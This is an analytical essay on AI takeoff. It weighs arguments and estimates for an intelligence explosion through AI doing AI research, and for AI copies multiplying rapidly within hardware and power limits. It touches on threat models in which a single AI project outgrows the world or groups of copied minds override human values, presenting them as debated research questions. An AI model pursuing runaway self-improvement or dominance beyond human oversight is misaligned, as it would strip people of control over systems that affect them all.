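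Driverless cars show that machines can learn a difficult physical skill. Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The cars also can't do anything except drive. These limits don't count against the models if AGI is defined as covering only cognitive work, but they would count heavily if AGI had to be able to build its own factories.

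Invention is the ability these systems are least certain to have. ARC Prize plans a new test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the skilful use of known ones. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He said this two months before the Riemann proof, which he could not have produced himself. The mathematicians now reading the proof have yet to judge whether it needed new ideas or a very thorough use of old ones.

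On a strict definition, nobody has yet shown that AGI exists, so premise 2 remains a prediction. That prediction is much safer than it was when Bostrom made it in 1998. He had to argue that machines would learn language and science at all. His critics now argue about more specific abilities, such as whether machines can remember what they did last month, label a possum or make coffee.

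## Would machines soon go far beyond human level?

Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all expected machines to pass human level quickly once they reached it, because an AGI could do AI research. But a chain of machines that each design a better one, as Good imagined, need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none gets more than about 21 per cent beyond the first. Chalmers uses the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that the gains keep pace, and much of the debate about takeoff is about whether it is true.

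### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = O/R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it increases. *O* is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, *O* rises with *I*. In the simplest version *O* = *aI* for some constant *a*, so a machine that is twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort. What happens next depends on *R*:

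- If *R* is a constant *k*, then dI/dt = (*a*/*k*)*I*. Intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time.
- If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *kI*, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort. Then dI/dt = *a*/*k*, and intelligence grows in a straight line.
- If *R* falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = *k*/*I*, then dI/dt = (*a*/*k*)*I*². Starting from *I*₀, intelligence at time *t* is *I*₀/(1 − *t*/*T*), where *T* = *k*/(*aI*₀). It becomes infinite at time *T*.

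If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the later ones take very different times:

| Rise in intelligence | *R* constant | *R* proportional to *I* | *R* proportional to 1/*I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 to 4 | 1 year | 2 years | 6 months |
| 4 to 8 | 1 year | 4 years | 3 months |
| 512 to 1,024 | 1 year | 512 years | 17 hours |
| Total, 1 to 1,024 | 10 years | 1,023 years | just under 2 years |

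In all three columns a machine improves itself and gets better at doing so. The columns differ only in how *R* changes as *I* rises, which the feedback argument doesn't establish. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adds that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, so nobody can simply measure which column applies. Bostrom argued that computers are physically easier to improve than brains, which is a reason to expect *R* to start low. But *R* might still climb once the machine has used up the easy improvements.

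Bostrom's example of runaway growth is even faster than the last column. According to Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so an equation like this can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

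### Chain reactions and human ancestors

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to work out what he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a machine gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He explains it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

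The delay matters for AI too. A machine might benefit from rewriting its own software within hours, but if it needs a new chip factory, the benefit takes years to arrive.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In an intelligence "fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computation, so millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an "explosion", a machine uses its gains to improve itself further, so quickly that it becomes far more capable than everyone else.

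Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor that lived about 4 million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago with a brain of roughly 900, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago with roughly 1,350. The second increase did not take ten times as long as the first. Natural selection itself was not improving, so in Bostrom's terms *O* was roughly constant, and *R* cannot have risen steeply. A machine that improved itself would have the further advantage of a rising *O*. Yudkowsky admits that this short version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Brain volume is not the same as intelligence, and selection for intelligence may have strengthened as social life became more complicated. If it did, *R* could also have risen without slowing brain growth.

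Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, read the same history differently in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that the ability to build a civilisation could appear suddenly in apes, as a by-product of other changes, because evolution was not selecting for it, whereas engineers select for usefulness at every step. He therefore expected people to be using a slightly worse AI before anyone built one that could transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expected, since the world economy currently takes more than twenty years to double.

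Christiano's argument makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but it does not rule out a threshold above which an AI could sustain its own improvement. A nuclear chain reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average looks much like one at 1.001 for a while, but only the second keeps growing. An AI just below the threshold might likewise seem like an ordinary product.

Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking machines would pass human level are stronger. Humans are the first species on Earth clever enough to build a technological civilisation, which does not make them the cleverest possible. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on the energy in food, and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. People have invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use these inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster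 neurons. A machine could use its inventions to make itself both larger and faster. In narrow fields, machines have already passed human level without slowing down near it. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

A game of Go has a clear winner, however, so the results can show when a program has played better than any human. A model that learns from human writing has no examples of superhuman work to copy, so it might level off near the best of what people have written. Training by trial and error avoids this problem where a computer can check the results, as it can in mathematics and programming.

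### One project or the whole economy

In their 2008 debate, Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about where the growth would happen. He argued that an intelligent system gets most of its power from many small pieces of knowledge and technique, which many people find and then copy, sell or leak to one another. A single project that improved one part of its system would still depend on everyone else for the rest, so it could not outgrow the world, just as one inventive town could not have had the Industrial Revolution by itself.

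Yudkowsky answered that a few design changes had separated humans from chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees did not share in them. He also doubted that AIs with different internal designs could easily exchange improvements.

Hanson thought that an economy full of artificial workers might take between a month and a year to double in size. Yudkowsky equates this with the outcome he calls "combustion", although he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

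So far, progress has mostly come the way Hanson expected. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. Thirteen models set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Each new record beat the last by about 2 points on average and never by much more than 6. Rivals also borrow ideas from one another. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

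This is weaker evidence about what happens after machines take over the research. People still did most of the research behind these models, and they spread discoveries when they change jobs, publish and talk. A company that ran its research with its own AI could keep more of its discoveries to itself.

Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI tests, took an even more sceptical view in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always tied to particular problems and surroundings, so there is no single quantity that a machine could increase without limit. He thought most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a very clever person raised without them would achieve little. He also argued that civilisation already improves itself. Scientists use their results to build better instruments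 and train more scientists, yet he thought science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

Brains matter as well as surroundings, since a chimpanzee brought up in a human home does not learn calculus. A new AI would also inherit all of civilisation's writing and software, so it would not start in the position of a child without books. Chollet's point about science is more serious, because it is evidence that *R* rises.

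### Harder ideas and missing data

Thorstad develops this point most fully, giving five reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow exponentially or faster for long enough to far exceed human intelligence.

Thorstad begins by arguing that claims of sustained runaway growth need very strong evidence. Fast growth often flattens out, so evidence that it has begun doesn't show that it will last. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve like Bostrom's third case to the world's population, which had been growing ever faster, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The real population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations had projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad's standard is fair for growth by a factor of thousands, but much less growth would put machines well ahead of people.

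Ideas also get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, so companies had to put more people and money into it.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle, because when progress needs several things at once, the one that is hardest to speed up limits the overall speed. If machines did 80 per cent of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 20 per cent at their usual speed, the project would finish at most five times faster.

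Physical resources are also limited. Chips need energy, factories and capital, and their components cannot shrink forever. These constraints guarantee an eventual limit, though probably not one near human level, since the brain reaches that level on 20 watts.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that growth in hardware or software produces equal growth in intelligence. Computing capacity that doubles every two years grows about 33 million times in fifty years, but it would be odd to say that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only a steady rise in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether a steady rise is small depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as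 much.

Benthall looked for the limits in one particular skill, prediction, which almost every other skill requires. He models a predicting machine as one that starts with some initial beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability as data come in. It can get better in four ways:

| Improvement | What limits it, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| Calculating more accurately | It cannot do better than an exact calculation |
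| Calculating faster | The speed of its hardware |
| Starting from better initial beliefs | It has no intelligent way to choose them without data |
| Getting better data | It has to interact with the outside world |

He concludes that a machine cannot improve its predictions much by rewriting itself, and that anyone worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

The limits are real, but a machine may start far below them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so the programs of 2012 were nowhere near the limit. Developers also routinely improve the equivalent of initial beliefs by trying different network designs and keeping those that learn best. Benthall's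 point about data is stronger. A machine can generate its own games of Go or check its own proofs, but it cannot find out what a new drug does to a patient by computing faster.

### AI research by AI

Recent versions of the argument involve a company whose AI systems do its AI research, instead of a single machine that rewrites itself. If the systems find a way to run on half the computation, the company can run twice as many of them on the same hardware, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this cycle a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress faster and faster.

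Whether machines would soon go far beyond human level depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, because each doubling of research then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if *r* is less than 1.

Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second takes six papers, or three months for two researchers, and the third takes 18 papers, or 4.5 months for four, so progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, or a month and a half, and the third takes a little over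 a month. If nothing else got in the way, efficiency would then grow without limit by the eighth month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

In this model, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 35 per cent longer if *r* is 0.7, and 37 per cent shorter if *r* is 3.

Thorstad's figures for computer chips give an *r* of about 5. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Chip research became far less productive, yet progress would have accelerated enormously if chips alone could have done the research. They could not, and the research effort counted here includes equipment as well as people. So even if ideas get harder to find, that alone does not rule out an explosion, because it matters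 how much harder they get.

Researchers can estimate *r* from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The fullest estimates come from Epoch AI, including those of Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, earlier Epoch estimate cited by Forethought | 1.4 (probably 0.8 to 2.4) |
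| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean if AI did all the research. The paper's writers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from the recent pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each further doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

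In their model, the rate of improvement is proportional to software quality raised to the power of about 1.4. In Bostrom's equation that power is 1 for exponential growth and 2 for his third case, so these estimates fall between the two.

The estimates are shaky, as Ho and Whitfill stress. The 90 per cent ranges for their three fields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values both above and below 1. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. Economists designed the underlying model for economies that grow a few per cent a year, and it has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. It therefore implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, even though experiments take time to finish.

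The estimates also mostly treat progress as adding more researchers, while Good and Yudkowsky were thinking of smarter ones. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would discover very little. But one brilliant researcher may discover more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the estimates understate the feedback.

Forecasts built on such figures can look more precise than they are. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later forecast from Forethought, complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees.

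### Are experiments the bottleneck?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If their number grows a millionfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, most of them may have to wait to run their tests.

Ho and Whitfill made a simple allowance for this. They estimated from AI companies' spending that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. A millionfold increase in labour alone would then raise total research input only a hundredfold, because the cube root of a million is 100. This cuts every estimate of *r* by two-thirds. Their own central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

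Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily companies can substitute labour for computing power. A bakery short of ovens gains little by hiring more bakers, but a firm short of lorries may manage with more drivers working shifts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of computing power by using more labour, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour the company adds.

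One study used data on wages, staff and the price of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58. On this estimate, an intelligence explosion is plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption by counting how many experiments similar to training a leading model a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power. Such experiments had become far more expensive as the leading models grew far larger. With this change, the elasticity came out at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion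 would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither result settles much, because there were only 27 observations and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

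The disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Forethought points out that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips can run more of them. But if the models worth testing grow at the same rate, the chips can run no more experiments than before. Researchers already use small models to predict how much larger ones will perform, and better AI researchers might extend this. But some ideas show their value only at full size. The transformer, for example, improves large models much more than small ones. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the question by randomly giving researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

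Two other things could slow progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and nobody can use the better model until training finishes. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, extra AI labour soon stops helping, and progress keeps accelerating only if machines learn to do the remaining tasks.

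### The evidence so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows that progress in AI has sped up. Epoch AI fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Among models that did not reason at length before answering, the highest score rose by about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a report from April 2026, also examined other measures, including METR's time horizons, and found the speed-up in some of them. But researchers at AI companies invented reasoning models, so this speed-up is not evidence of AI improving itself.

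There may have been another break in the trend in the autumn of 2026. The trend since 2024 implied a record of 168 in mid-November, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend but just inside the range. One or two models cannot establish a new trend. The index's points also have no natural unit, a problem Benthall found in Bostrom's equation, so a straight line on the index does not show whether intelligence itself is growing linearly, exponentially or faster.

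AI now does much of the work inside the companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In 2023, models could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, but the best can now complete some that take experts hours or days. An automated system has generated a research idea, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review, though for a workshop, where standards are sometimes lower than at a main conference.

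These shares do not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Writing code is only part of AI research, and a team that writes code five times faster may still wait just as long for its experiments. Some of the work is also still too hard for AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails on research debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can solve. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

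The best measurement of the pace of progress comes from METR, an outside team whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

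METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI's help alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. This suggests that Hanson was right about how easily innovations transfer. The company had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

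AI could double the pace of research once, by taking over the routine work, and then leave it at the new level. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising because each improvement in AI would speed up the next. METR compared two periods, which is too few to tell a one-time speedup from an explosion. Showing an explosion would require further periods, each faster than the last, after accounting for growth in chips and staff.

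METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extends the trend and suggests that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in less than a year. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on very little data. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution is not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

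Machines could go far beyond human level even if *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7, AI does all the research, and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes longer, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

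## How fast could artificial agents multiply?

Machines could become far more numerous even if they stopped getting smarter. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom pointed out that artificial minds are software, so once the first one exists, making another costs almost nothing, "hardware aside". He concluded that they could soon exist in great numbers. Almost all the limits on how fast they could multiply are limits on hardware.

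It takes about twenty years to raise and train a skilled person, and training one surgeon doesn't make the next one any quicker to train. If minds could be copied, Hanson told Gizmodo, people could turn a single trained lawyer into a billion equally good ones. AI models can already be copied this way. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes in a compact format, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Downloading them at one gigabit a second would take a little over an hour. A company that already has the model running doesn't need to download it again, because one set of parameters can serve hundreds of conversations at once, and each new conversation is in effect another copy.

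### What copies share

All copies of a model start with the same skills. If a developer trains the model to read X-rays better and installs the new parameters everywhere, every copy improves on the same day. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could pool what they learn at work, and so gain experience much faster than people do. Today's models don't learn from ordinary use, so the developer has to collect the lessons and train the model on them, or keep them as notes that other copies can read.

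Copies also share faults. If ten human reviewers each independently miss a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. If ten copies of a model have the same blind spot, the tenth will probably miss whatever the first one missed. A second copy does catch some mistakes, because their output is partly random and they may have been given different documents, but it is a poor check on anything the model learned wrongly in training.

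### Counting copies

Imagine a very large model that uses a trillion (10¹²) parameters for every token. At about two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second then needs

2 × 10¹² × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

which is within Carlsmith's main range for the brain. A data centre that can perform 10²¹ FLOP/s, somewhat less than Colossus 2, could run

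10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million copies

Real models may need much less. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token. At 100 billion, the same data centre could run 50 million copies.

The hardware that trains a model can also run many copies of it, because training processes trillions of tokens in a few months, far more than one copy could read or write in that time. The 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, could run 500,000 copies of the imaginary model as soon as training ended. The first AGI could therefore have a large population within days, without any more chips. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025.

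The number of copies differs from the number of workers they could replace. Epoch AI tried to convert one into the other in October 2025, starting from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make it equivalent to 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate counts only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

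### Memory and long tasks

The figure of 5 million copies assumes that the chips never have to wait for data. But to write each token, they first have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, whose memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, would take just under a thousandth of a second to fetch Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of parameters. The arithmetic for a single conversation takes far less time, so the processors would mostly be idle. Operators avoid this by running hundreds of conversations together, so that each fetch serves all of them.

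Each conversation also needs its own stored calculations about the text so far, which the chips must reread for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, these take up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000. Long tasks therefore take up more memory and more of the chips' capacity to read from it.

Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so if arithmetic were the only limit, the rack could process about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI, which checked its calculations against real measurements, estimated that the rack would write about 400,000 tokens a second if the model read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote. Reading those tokens accounts for part of the difference. The table shows the results of the same method for 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end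 of 2025.

| Tokens read before writing 1,000 | Tokens written per second | Copies, at 35 tokens a second each |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

An agent that works on a large program for hours is closer to the bottom row, but the estimate treats every request as a fresh start, and an agent that continues the same task can reuse much of what it has stored. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled how operators have to trade the speed of each copy against the cost of each token, so a company that wants faster copies would get fewer of them for its money.

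### "Hardware aside"

Copies are cheap only if the hardware to run them already exists. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips when Epoch AI put its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts and its capital cost at $35 billion. If its chips ran at their maximum, it could run 3.5 million copies of the imaginary model, and each copy would need about 300 watts and $10,000 worth of buildings and equipment. But Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum when serving users. At 10 per cent, each copy would need $100,000 worth of buildings and equipment and 3 kilowatts, or 150 times the power of a human brain, though that may still be a good price for a skilled worker who never sleeps.

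Copies can therefore multiply only as fast as chips and software allow. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, the world could run about ten times as many copies of a given ability each year, with the number doubling every three or four months. This is much slower than the minutes or hours that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined without hardware limits, but far faster than any human population has grown.

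A developer could expand its computing capacity faster for a while by taking over chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing for research and training that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip in the world, its capacity would have risen about ninefold, and further growth would have required new chips.

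Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that AGI might arrive during a glut of computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found signs of a shortage instead, with demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them growing 3.4-fold. Memory is especially scarce. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, blames AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory for shortages across several industries. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that manufacturers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that financial firms paid anyway. But the shortage may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late 2026. Newer hardware is also better suited to running agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run them grew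 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*, 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Developers can build a large site in under two years, but many then have to wait for a grid connection. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle's computers alone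 can now draw about a gigawatt, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

AI's share of the projected increase averages about 44 gigawatts. At 3 kilowatts each, that would power about 15 million more copies of the imaginary model, compared with roughly 3.5 billion human workers. But if algorithms kept getting three times as efficient every year for five years, the same electricity would power about 3.6 billion copies. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue. Electricity supply makes billions of copies unlikely in the next year or two, but it does not rule them out for the 2030s.

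The price of a given level of performance has also fallen. Gundlach and colleagues measured it by the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on the price per token, ranged from 9 to 900. Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one of Chollet's ARC tests. The first AGI might be similarly expensive. If so, only a few copies could run at first, and large numbers would follow a year or two later. Bostrom acknowledged that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into a single great intellect than to divide it among copies.

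### An economy of copied minds

Hanson had worked out some of the economic consequences before Bostrom's paper, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined that people learn to emulate brains before they can build human-level AI in any other way. He expected the emulations to reproduce quickly and wages to fall, while total wealth rose.

Competition from artificial agents would lower wages. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another, and the extra copies push the price of the work down towards the running cost. A person who competes for the same work has to accept that price too, even if it is too low to live on. While chips are scarce, employers bid up the rent for them, so much of the gain goes to the chips' owners.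 Wages would therefore fall only as fast as the supply of hardware grew.

Competition already lowers the price of some AI models. Any company with enough chips can offer Kimi K2.6, and its developer charges $4 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's price is close to the cost of running it and that about half the price of OpenAI's models is profit. Competition explains only part of the difference in price, because GPT-5.5 was also the better model and probably a bigger one.

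Hanson also expected natural selection to shape what the emulations want. If one emulation in a thousand is willing to be copied for very low pay, ten doublings would produce 1,024 willing emulations, more than the 999 reluctant ones. Most emulations would then value life even when it was hard or short. This applies less directly to today's AI models, because developers deliberately train their motives and decide which models to copy. But customers also select among models, and their choices may favour traits that nobody intended.

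Ordinary humans could do well or badly in such an economy, depending on what they owned. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that humans in Hanson's world would have a great life, and that robots would dominate them no more than workers dominate shareholders. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, quotes his bleaker version, in which most humans are very poor and live on meagre savings or state subsidies. Caplan's comparison applies only to people who own shares or similar assets, and most people own little that would pay them an income.

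Copies might also cooperate unusually well. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A human firm has to pay, supervise and sometimes sue its staff because their interests differ from its own. Copies of one loyal mind would have much less reason to cheat one another. Shulman thought that such groups might override human values but could also help solve global problems that need cooperation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated the paper as additional support for Yudkowsky's view, which Hanson had long disputed, that a single mind would soon rule the world.
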